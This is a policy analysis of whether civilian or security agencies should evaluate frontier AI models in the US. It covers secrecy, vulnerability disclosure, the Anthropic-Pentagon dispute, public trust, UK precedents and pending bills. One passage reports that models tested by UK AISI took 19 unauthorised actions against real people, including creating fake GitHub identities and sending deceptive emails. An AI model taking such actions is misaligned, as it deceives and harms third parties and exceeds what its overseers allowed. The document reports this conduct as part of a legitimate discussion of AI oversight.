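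AI also creates two difficulties for the process. The first is the number of flaws. The government reported disclosing 39 through the process in the 2023 budget year, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands. A board cannot debate thousands of flaws one at a time, so it would need a general rule, such as telling the vendor unless an agency argues for an exception within days.

The other difficulty is confidentiality. The 2017 charter allows exceptions when an agreement with a partner restricts disclosure, and the June order has the government agree on confidentiality terms with developers. Those terms should protect the developer's model, but if they also covered everything the model found, a flaw in another company's software could escape the normal review. The order's new clearinghouse for software flaws offers a quicker route to a repair, and Anthropic has promised to take part.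 But the clearinghouse would help only if NSA had to send it the flaws found in classified tests.

In December 2013, a review group that President Obama had appointed after the Snowden leaks recommended removing much of this conflict. Its five members advised him to make NSA purely a foreign intelligence agency and to move its defensive directorate to a separate agency in the Defense Department. They also wanted different people to lead NSA and Cyber Command. They thought the government should normally get unknown flaws repaired, and should use one for spying only rarely and briefly, after senior officials from several agencies had reviewed the case.

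Obama left one officer in charge of both NSA and Cyber Command. In 2016 NSA went against the group's main advice and merged its offensive and defensive directorates, then set up a new cybersecurity directorate inside the agency in 2019. A respectable argument for keeping offense and defense together is that people who break into systems know best how to defend them. A separate defensive agency could have tested AI models without wanting to keep their flaws secret, but it would have had to rely on NSA for information about the newest attacks.

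### One official sets the threshold and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both helps set the threshold for a covered model and decides which models cross it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. If the benchmark overstated a model's ability, for example, the director would be applying a faulty test that the NSA had helped write.

Many agencies both write and apply standards, but this case is unusual because the standard and the reasons for a decision are both secret. A company that disagrees with an ordinary regulator can usually read the rule and appeal. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration whether developers would have any way to appeal, whether independent experts would take part, and which agencies would decide. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, according to Campus Technology.

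The federation wants the Defense Department to choose independent assessors from federally funded research centres such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for income. The government already uses a similar process for cloud services, which outside assessors check before it approves them.

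These centres would be a good defence against industry capture, but a weaker one against NSA's second mission. Many depend on the Defense Department for work, and they already have relationships with the agencies whose tests they would check. An assessor with a different sponsor, or one that also reported to Congress, would find it easier to tell NSA that its threshold was wrong.

The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get a covered model early. Of everything in the scheme, the list of partners most resembles the favours Stigler wrote about. A bank or software company that can use a powerful model before its competitors gains better security and perhaps a commercial advantage, so companies have reason to lobby for a place. Without published criteria, a company left off the list could not show that officials had treated it unfairly.

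## How does the choice of agency affect trust?

A civilian tester can usually earn more trust from the public and from foreign governments than NSA can, because it can publish its work. It loses most of that advantage when officials stop it from publishing. Developers want a tester that keeps secrets well, which favours NSA, but they also want one with no other use for their models, which favours CAISI.

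### What developers hand over

A developer that submits an unreleased model gives the tester access to its most valuable product, often with reduced safeguards. The tester may also learn the launch date and the model's weaknesses. Theft would do the most damage, because anyone who copied the model's files would have the model without paying to train it. A leaked score or launch date would matter less but could still help a competitor. The government might also use the model for something the developer had refused to allow.

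NSA has guarded secrets for decades, although it lost the EternalBlue hacking tool and the documents that Snowden leaked. It seems to have done better with other people's secrets, since no manufacturer in Lipner's account of the Orange Book accuses it of misusing a design. But NSA's hackers had little use for an American mainframe's login system, whereas they very much want a model that finds software flaws.

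The White House's unpublished framework would reportedly guard against theft by having officials keep submitted models in high-security environments and log access in detail (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Employees would also have limited access, which Nolan takes to mean the developer's own staff. That would stop a company from using a dangerous model internally before anyone else had examined it. But a developer that relies on its newest model to write code could also lose it for up to a month.

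A developer could reasonably ask for the access logs, a deadline for deleting any copies, and a written limit on what the agency may do with the model. Years of testing without a leak would be better evidence than any promise, but CAISI and its predecessor have tested models only since 2024, and NSA's programme is newer.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The fear that the government might use a model in ways its developer forbids comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The two signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. When they renegotiated it in early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply-chain risk.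 The designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing authorised work. Anthropic was considering a further appeal (Huamani, *Federal court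 says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

NSA, which belongs to the same department, kept using Anthropic's most powerful model, Mythos Preview. Two people told Axios that the agency had the model when only about 40 organisations did, and one of the two sources said that other parts of the department were using it too. So the military was expanding its use of Anthropic's tools while arguing in court that they threatened national security. These positions are not quite contradictory, because some defence officials mainly feared that the company would let them down when they needed it, and an agency can use a model to look for holes in its own networks without depending on it in a war.

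The dispute gives each side reason to suspect the other during a test. NSA might wonder whether Anthropic had submitted the same model it planned to sell, but it could check by also testing the released version. Anthropic might wonder whether NSA was using the model for surveillance, and Anthropic could not see what happened on a classified network. CAISI has no weapons or surveillance programme of its own, so giving it a model is less worrying, although evaluators from security agencies can take part in its tests.

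Anthropic has nevertheless kept cooperating. It let NSA use Mythos, and on 30 June it published a promise to give government testers earlier access to its best models. But the government lifted the last export controls on the company's products the same day. A company that has just had its models shut down may cooperate whether or not it trusts the agency, so developers' participation is weak evidence of trust.

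### Complaints from smaller firms

The largest developers at least knew what was in the framework. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that various smaller companies also attended the White House meeting about it on 4 August. But one of Nolan's sources said only a handful of firms were present when officials discussed the framework itself.

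The framework reportedly covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present a national security risk, but the same source said that officials had not clearly defined either term. A small developer would therefore have trouble predicting whether its next model would qualify. Firms that release open-weight models did not know whether they could submit one voluntarily. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. Others thought that excluding open-weight models could help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles. Both effects are possible, since a firm could save time before a release and lose customers afterwards.

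Koopman pointed out that a firm cannot refuse the designation. Breaking Defense quoted a post in which Koopman also complained that NSA makes the designation with "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The designation might frighten customers or advertise how powerful the model is. Either way, it matters more to a firm with one product than to Google.

Smaller firms would have more reason to trust the scheme if they could read its definitions and appeal against a designation. NSA could allow both without revealing any test questions. A civilian agency would not necessarily do better, because it was the White House that decided not to publish the framework.

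### What researchers and the public can see

Researchers need enough detail to repeat a test or find a mistake in it. Most other people will never read a technical report, but they can see whether independent experts agree with it, and whether the tester publishes findings that embarrass a developer, the government or itself.

Senator Budd made the researchers' case in a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish again (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He described CAISI's experts as a trusted resource for the leading American developers. If he was right, several years of publishing had not driven those developers away, although most of CAISI's public reports were about Chinese models and gave American companies little to resent.

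The officials stopped the reports amid growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons, according to the Wall Street Journal account that Gizmodo summarised. This concern is a good reason to withhold a working attack or the details of a dangerous experiment, but a poor reason to stop every report. The officials may also have had a bureaucratic motive. One of them was Cairncross, who had proposed a rival evaluation centre in May, and some of his colleagues thought the June order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

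The centre then released reports on Chinese models in July and August, but in November the Associated Press reported that it had stopped publishing its research. The article, on ABC News, contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash-test cars and publish the results. The comparison is fair for harm to a model's own users but works less well for hacking. A report that a model will write attacks could help a criminal choose which model to use, while a poor crash rating does not help anyone attack the driver.

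People who disagree about regulation criticized the framework's secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public could not work if only technology companies knew its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about overregulation, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who is sponsoring a bill for civilian oversight, was the only person Nolan quoted whose main point was the choice of agency. She said AI governance belonged where people could see and question it.

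Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued under the public records law for the secret US framework for evaluating AI. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly". A records request can force an agency to respond, but not to release properly classified material. This is one practical reason to keep as much of the testing as possible unclassified, whichever agency does it.

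### Whom do Americans trust?

No major poll of 2026 seems to have asked Americans to choose between CAISI and NSA. The closest is from October, when a progressive polling group asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the leading answers were:

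| Body | Share who picked it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and industry | 48% |
| A new federal agency for AI, like the Food and Drug Administration | 33% |
| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations | 21% |
| None of those listed | 17% |

The Food and Drug Administration is a civilian agency, so the second answer somewhat supports civilian testing. But regulating is broader than testing, and a hypothetical new agency has no past failures for people to hold against it. The result also suggests that many people would rather not rely on either the government or the companies.

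Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The private auditors that six developers have promised to hire will therefore need to show that they are independent of the companies paying them.

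*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 people in which only 31 per cent of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI and 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job. The president is in charge of both CAISI and NSA, so either agency would probably face some of the same distrust if it seemed to speak for the White House.

*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, suggests that people don't always trust civilian agencies more than security agencies. In a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, about half had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military to develop AI in the public's interest, almost exactly the same share as for university researchers. Intelligence agencies ranked lower, and the civilian federal government lower still. The military's secrecy had evidently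 not destroyed public confidence in it at that time. However, the survey predates ChatGPT and covered who should build AI rather than who should test it, so it is weak evidence of current opinion on testing.

### What allies and the European Union want

Foreign governments must decide whether to act on an American verdict about a model. They can judge the verdict best by running the same tests themselves, which requires access to both the test method and the model. In June 2026, many of them saw how easily they could lose access to a model when the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to shut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 everywhere.

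Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, responded that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". She also said the episode showed why Europe needed to depend less on foreign technology, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Two days later the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was more conciliatory. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'* reported that she told a G7 meeting Europe and America used each other's trusted technology and needed to be "strong partners in AI".

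The European Union then tried to get its own access. Its July cybersecurity plan consisted mostly of recommendations and relied on negotiated access to American models, according to Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026). AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that the agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 by September. Selected partners had received the model three months earlier, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

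None of these officials said they disbelieved American test results. They were arguing about access. But a government that spends months negotiating to test a model itself does not want to depend entirely on someone else's verdict. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the EU also maintains that its own AI law gives regulators the tools they need, but that legal experts question how far those powers reach.

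### The international network

Governments can also make their tests easier to compare. In 2024 several of them formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that they met in Seoul in July 2026 to show one another their tools and discuss the difficulties of testing AI agents, and that they completed their first guide to good practice.

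Members that share a testing method need not accept one another's results, but they can understand their disagreements more easily. Under the Common Criteria for computer security, members went further and formally recognised one another's evaluations. Those criteria were published, however, and it is hard to see how governments could extend the arrangement to a benchmark that most of them are not allowed to read.

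The American centre has kept its standing with British testers despite its troubles at home. In October, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) named the centre as one of the technical authorities the institute works with. Their joint report on Kimi K3 is better evidence, since two governments were willing to endorse the same published numbers.

The United States could share classified results with some allies. It has long exchanged signals intelligence with its Five Eyes partners, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but only three of the network's nine other members belong to that group. Even a government that received a classified result might be unable to show it to the banks and hospitals that needed to act on it.

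An ally would probably believe a warning from NSA more readily than reassurance. A government that takes precautions against a false alarm loses only some time and money. Reassurance is harder to accept because NSA might want foreign software to stay vulnerable. Such suspicion led foreign experts to reject the agency's Simon and Speck ciphers. A civilian tester can face suspicion too. A foreign reader might discount CAISI's criticism of a Chinese model because the centre's duties include promoting American technology.

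Some people would like another country to do the testing. If the United States and China cannot inspect each other's models, a third country or an international body might do it for both. South Korea hopes to benefit from this idea, according to *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다* (김, 2026), an article in ZDNet Korea. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair, has suggested that Britain lead the work on international safety standards, according to *AI 안전 평가 선도하는 영국…한국도 국제무대 나설 수 있을까* (김, 2026), from the same outlet. A neutral tester would still need access from the developers, and the developers' home governments could withdraw it.

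### Does secrecy destroy trust?

Secrecy did a lot of damage to trust in encryption. Outsiders suspected the S-boxes in DES for about 15 years, although NSA's advice had made them stronger. Banks adopted DES anyway because they needed a cipher and had NSA's endorsement. Anthropic likewise relied on nuclear experts who could not tell it why a particular answer was dangerous. People can trust a secret judgement if they think well of the person making it and have no better evidence, but they then have no way to notice when that person is wrong.

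A testing agency needs the trust of developers, who want to keep their unreleased products secret. They would share much less with the agency if every test report described those products in detail, so complete openness could leave the public with fewer tests to read about.

It would be irresponsible to publish some results, such as an attack on software that nobody has repaired, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, or instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. Scores are less risky to publish, but not harmless. When CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks involving software attacks, it told criminals that a free model would help them. But criminals could have learned this in an afternoon by asking the model, whereas a company choosing software probably would not have run that test.

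UK AISI's experience is good evidence that an agency can publish its findings without driving developers away. In August it disclosed that models it was testing had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models had created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The disclosure embarrassed both companies and AISI. OpenAI still let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November.

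### Publishing part of a result

A tester does not have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The main options differ in what they let outsiders check:

| What the tester publishes | What outsiders can check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Methods, such as types of task and scoring rules | Whether the test makes sense | Developers may train models to pass it |
| A summary of the verdict and the access the testers had | Whether similar models get similar verdicts | Attackers learn which models are most useful |
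| A fuller report after a delay | Whether the verdict was right | Newer models may have replaced the one tested |

CAISI is already publishing methods, such as its draft guide to measuring uplift, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Jake Taylor, who set up the American centre and now runs an AI company, wants the benchmarks themselves to be public and easy to interpret (Taylor, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, 2026). That would suit many tests, and for the others the tester could publish a few sample questions and keep the rest private.

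Summaries should include the conditions of the test. In September, more than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter asking outside evaluators to disclose their methods, their findings and the kind of access they had, and asking companies to let evaluators report disagreements (AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026)). The letter concerns private evaluators working inside companies, but a government tester could follow the same rules. For example, it could state that it had a model for 12 days with the safeguards off. This would reveal almost nothing sensitive, and readers would know how much weight to give the verdict.

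Security researchers usually report a software flaw to the vendor first and publish it after it is fixed. A tester could likewise delay publishing a model's results. UK AISI published its Zero Energy findings on GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks after the model's release. Publishing after a longer delay would often pose little security risk, because freely available models have been only about four months behind closed ones at hacking. A report that arrives a year late helps nobody decide which model to use, but it is still valuable because officials know somebody will eventually check their work.

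NSA could let people check that it had not changed a secret threshold to favour a company, without their having to trust the agency. Before testing, it would write down the threshold and the test, add a long random number, and run the text through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that nobody can turn back into the text. It would publish only the fingerprint. Without the random number, outsiders could guess likely thresholds until one matched. When NSA later released the text and the random number, anyone could calculate the fingerprint again and see whether it was the same. This would not show that the test was any good, and it depends on NSA eventually releasing the text, or at least showing it to a congressional committee.

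## Can the work be divided between agencies?

Britain already divides the work. A civilian institute tests AI models with help from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. From 2010, GCHQ also oversaw a laboratory that looked for flaws in equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Both have produced public findings. In the United States, members of Congress and a think tank have proposed several ways to split the work, but each leaves at least one function of custody with a weak institution.

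### UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre

The British government set up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 and turned it into the institute now called UK AISI that November. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Like CAISI, it has no regulatory powers and depends on developers to let it test their models. It started with £100 million, much more than CAISI did, according to *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists.

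AISI's main security partner is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which the government created in 2016 by merging the defensive side of GCHQ with several smaller bodies. The NCSC openly advises companies and the public, but it is part of GCHQ, which, like NSA, both protects communications and spies on foreign ones. Under rules that GCHQ published in 2018, the NCSC's chief executive chairs the committee that hears the hardest cases about whether to keep a software flaw secret. This gives the defenders strong influence, but GCHQ runs the whole process, whereas in the United States several departments share such decisions.

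AISI and the NCSC divide the work roughly by stage. For AISI's hardest hacking test, the NCSC reviewed the design, AISI ran the test and published the results, and the NCSC then told organisations how to respond. This arrangement let AISI get expert criticism of its test without becoming an intelligence agency, and it spared the NCSC from negotiating with developers for access to their models.

AISI has also recruited from GCHQ. Its interim director since September 2025 came from there, as Transformer first reported. Someone with that background knows what GCHQ can offer and whom to ask for it, and GCHQ may share more with a former colleague. The same ties could make AISI reluctant to disagree with GCHQ. AISI's own technical staff can check advice about how models behave, which gives it some protection. The American standards bureau had no comparable staff when it asked NSA about ciphers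 in the 1970s.

The hardest test for the partnership would come if a model found a software flaw that GCHQ wanted to use for spying. AISI would have to choose between helping GCHQ keep the flaw secret and protecting the software's users by getting it fixed. No such case has become public yet.

### The Huawei evaluation centre

In 2005, BT, Britain's largest telephone company, chose Huawei as a supplier for its new network. Officials worried that the Chinese government could use the equipment to spy on or disrupt British communications. Under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in 2010. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held high-level British security clearances. They read Huawei's source code and examined its equipment for flaws that an attacker could use.

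In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself, and wanted GCHQ staff to run the centre. A government review decided to leave the staff on Huawei's payroll, partly because employees had better access to the company's code and engineers. But the review gave GCHQ a leading role in choosing the senior staff. It also recommended an oversight board, which began work in 2014.

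The head of GCHQ's cyber-security work chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. The other members came from government departments and British telecoms companies. Every year the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked whether the centre operated independently of Huawei's headquarters, and the board published a report.

The first three reports were reassuring. In 2018 the board said it could give "only limited assurance" that the centre's work had dealt with the risks to national security. Its March 2019 report explained why. The software for one mobile base station contained 70 complete copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. An engineer who repaired a flaw in one copy could easily miss the others. The centre also could not be sure the source code it had read was the code running in British networks, because Huawei had no reliable way of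 building the same program twice.

The NCSC did not think that the Chinese state had caused these defects. It blamed poor engineering, which could let in any capable attacker.

Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its software. The board reported in 2019 that it had seen no material progress on the problems it had raised a year earlier. In its next report, it described flaws in broadband equipment so serious that British operators had to take extraordinary steps to protect their networks.

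The government used this evidence in January 2020, when it decided to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of the new 5G mobile networks and limit it to 35 per cent of the rest. That July it banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was new American sanctions, which cut Huawei off from chips that relied on American technology. The NCSC concluded that it could not be confident about the security of the replacement chips.

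The centre was better at finding problems than at getting Huawei to fix them. But its record weakens the argument that a security agency has to test in secret, because the board could publish its verdict and reasons without revealing individual flaws to attackers. Huawei's funding did not prevent harsh findings, probably because GCHQ helped choose the senior testers and chaired the board that judged their work. Who appoints private AI auditors may therefore matter more than who pays them.

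Huawei also had a strong reason to cooperate, since it would probably have lost its British business otherwise. An American AI developer has less to lose by refusing a British test.

The two British arrangements assign the functions of custody as follows:

| Function | UK AISI | Huawei centre |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the tests | AISI, with advice from the NCSC | The centre, with guidance from GCHQ |
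| Holding access | AISI, if the developer agrees | The centre's cleared staff |
| Running the tests | AISI | The centre |
| Judging the result | AISI | The oversight board, advised by the NCSC |
| Deciding who learns it | AISI publishes many of its findings | The board published a yearly report; Huawei and the operators learned of individual flaws |
| Acting on it | Developers make changes; the NCSC warns the public | Huawei, the operators and ministers |
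| Likeliest failure | A developer withdraws access | Huawei fails to make the repairs |

### The bills before Congress

American legislators disagree about whether the main tester should be CAISI, the Energy Department or private companies. Six bills or drafts are relevant here:

| Bill | Who would do most of the testing | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Introduced in September 2025 |
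| Great American AI Act | Private auditors licensed by CAISI | Draft released in June 2026; its sponsors then tried to pass parts of it separately |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI | House Science Committee approved it in June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Private auditors licensed by Commerce | Introduced in July 2026, since revised |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft, early December 2026 |
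| MONITOR Act | Private auditors | Announced on 3 December 2026 |

Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

### A civilian lead with classified tests

The AI Security and Innovation Act would make the fewest changes. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) keeps the centre inside NIST and lets it make agreements with developers to run "classified or unclassified evaluations". The evaluations would cover biological, chemical and nuclear dangers as well as hacking. Participation would stay voluntary, and the centre would have no power to make or enforce rules.

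The bill would give the director a place in any White House process on AI policy and the right to send assessments straight to the National Security Council. That might have helped in June 2026, when the centre tested Anthropic's model but had little influence on the decision to restrict it. But a place in the process would not oblige anyone to follow the centre's advice.

The centre would also have 180 days to publish a definition of the AI systems it covers, developed with the Director of National Intelligence and others. Since the NSA's classified threshold would still apply under the president's order, a developer could face two definitions, one public and one secret. A developer whose model met both would have to arrange separate tests.

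The bill's confidentiality rules would encourage developers to cooperate. Publishing information supplied by a developer would require that developer's consent, and no government could use the information to regulate the developer's related activities. But it is unclear whether a test score CAISI produced itself would count as the developer's information. If it did, CAISI would need permission to criticise American models but not Chinese ones. The restriction on regulation might also prevent the officials best placed to act on a dangerous result from using it.

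Money is another weakness. The bill authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would have to provide the money in separate spending laws. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee, $20 million would pay for 57 people, with nothing left for computing. The centre could use the bill's special pay rules to hire only 15 experts.

Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, proposed amendments to raise the budget to $100 million and remove the limit of 15 experts, then withdrew both. The committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, and the committee's chairman promised to work on the budget, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer attributes the low budget to a House rule that held the bill to the appropriations committee's $20 million ceiling.

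The Federation's 2025 memo sets out a much larger version, called CAISI+. It would stay in the Commerce Department and employ 80 to 150 technical staff. It would have a highly secure computing facility with no connection to outside networks, for tests that need a copy of the model or secret data such as nuclear weapons designs. Less sensitive tests could run at the Energy Department's laboratories. The director would be the president's main adviser on AI risks.

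The secure facility would not need many computers. The memo cites an estimate that evaluation takes 128 to 512 advanced AI chips, whereas Meta used 16,000 to train one of its Llama models. The main difficulty is keeping out a foreign intelligence service. The memo estimates that the facility would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up, 15 to 28 times the centre's current yearly appropriation, and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Without such a facility, the memo says, the centre should not hold copies of the most capable models, because the risk of theft would be too great.

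CAISI+ would be large enough to check NSA's advice. But it would take about 18 months to build, and NSA would still have no obligation to share the flaws it keeps secret or its knowledge of foreign networks.

### Should CAISI leave NIST?

The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte drafted with Representative Lori Trahan, would have moved CAISI out of NIST but kept it in the Commerce Department, with $100 million in authorised funding. The AI Security and Innovation Act only allows the commerce secretary to study moving CAISI within the department. No bill in this group would move CAISI to another department.

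Leaving NIST would give CAISI's director a more senior position and probably more attention from the secretary. That would help if the centre's main problem is that it has too little influence. But NIST gives the centre some distance from politics, and the bill requires its publications to go through the review procedures that NIST's laboratories use. A director who worked more closely with the secretary could find it harder to publish something the secretary disliked.

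### Research centres as independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres assess models for the June order. NSA would then have to consider a second opinion from people with security clearances. The Federation admits that this would take extra time and money, but argues that both are manageable.

Its list of possible assessors includes the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. NSA sponsors that centre, so it would be a poor choice to judge NSA's benchmark.

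The civilian side could sponsor an assessor instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* recommends a new federally funded centre for the Commerce Department. The centre would work on measuring and evaluating models, and could pay salaries closer to industry's than an ordinary government office can. It would need time to recruit, and would compete with CAISI for the same few experts. If it did most of the technical work, CAISI might also lose the ability to judge the quality of that work.

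### The Energy Department as host

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Energy Department test frontier AI and require developers of the most advanced systems to take part. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes adversarial tests at least as tough as the attacks officials expect, with outside assessors and blind evaluations where feasible. A developer that released a model without complying, including an open-weight model, would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

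The department is civilian and already has the classified laboratories and weapons experts that some tests need. Compulsory access would also stop developers from punishing a tester by withdrawing.

The ban on release would apply to developers that don't take part, whether or not their models are safe. Developers would receive formal reports on the risks, but a bad report would not by itself keep a model off the market. The department would also duplicate CAISI's work unless Congress told one of them to stop.

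The department also has a conflict of interest because, as Transformer points out, it has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. If it relied on those companies for its research while testing their products, its officials would have some of the Atomic Energy Commission's reasons to be lenient.

### Private auditors or government inspectors?

Under the Great American AI Act, the government would have set the standard and private companies would have done the testing. Large developers would have had to hire "independent verification organizations", licensed and supervised by CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in favour of the draft, compares this to an independent crash test. CAISI would decide how much risk was acceptable after working with the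 security agencies and outside experts. If an auditor found a product too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could go to court.

The draft would also have overridden many state AI laws, so it lost most of its Democratic support. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which kept the private auditors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

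The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains how the July version would work. Developers with more than $5 billion in gross revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months would have to keep a licensed auditor, who could see unredacted records at any time. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend the model's development or use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days, renewable, on a full one. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court.

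This version makes it unusually clear who acts, since no other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent some of the confusion of June 2026, although an official could still try to use export controls by citing a different reason.

It is less clear who should decide whether a developer has reduced a model's risks enough for its expected benefits to outweigh them. The bill would leave that decision mainly to the auditor, a private firm. But the decision is partly political, because people disagree about how many jobs or medical discoveries would justify a small chance of many deaths.

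Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* defends having Commerce license private auditors on the grounds that AI industry specialists have more expertise and capacity than the government, and that Commerce can change its licensing criteria as the technology changes. But auditors compete for customers, and a developer may prefer a lenient one. The bill addresses this mainly through licensing and a yearly report from Congress's auditors on whether the private firms are still independent. Licensing would at least go further than the accord under which six companies promised to hire auditors by the end of December.

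Commerce might not have the staff to supervise the testers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the July bill never mentions CAISI. The bill instead gives the work to a new under secretary for AI security, whom the commerce secretary could appoint without the Senate's approval. The department's expertise in testing could then be in CAISI while a separate office licensed the testers.

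The newest bills would give the government more power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. MONITOR would require approval before any advanced model is released but, like FRONTIER, would rely on private auditors.

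The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they were released or used internally. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and CAISI could limit how fast companies increased their models' abilities. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but criticise the 18-month delay before most of its provisions would take effect.

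Government evaluators would not need to please a customer, but they would spend their careers working alongside the people whose models they tested. Rotating them between companies would make them less likely to adopt one company's assumptions.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with only about five leading developers, a government testing team could be faster and more independent than a private auditing industry that does not yet exist. Reviewing a proposal for compulsory CAISI tests before release, the institute objected that CAISI could not block a model and that a developer could release one anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed tester would be easy to ignore under such a deadline, but without one it could hold up a product for months, as NSA's computer evaluators did in the 1980s.

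The main American proposals divide custody in these ways:

| Function | CAISI under the AI Security and Innovation Act | Research centres under the June order | Energy Department bill | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the tests | CAISI | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Energy Department | Commerce sets minimum rules; developers write their own risk thresholds |
| Holding access | CAISI, if the developer agrees | Research centre, if the developer agrees | Energy Department | Licensed auditor |
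| Running the tests | CAISI | Research centre | Energy Department and outside assessors | Licensed auditor |
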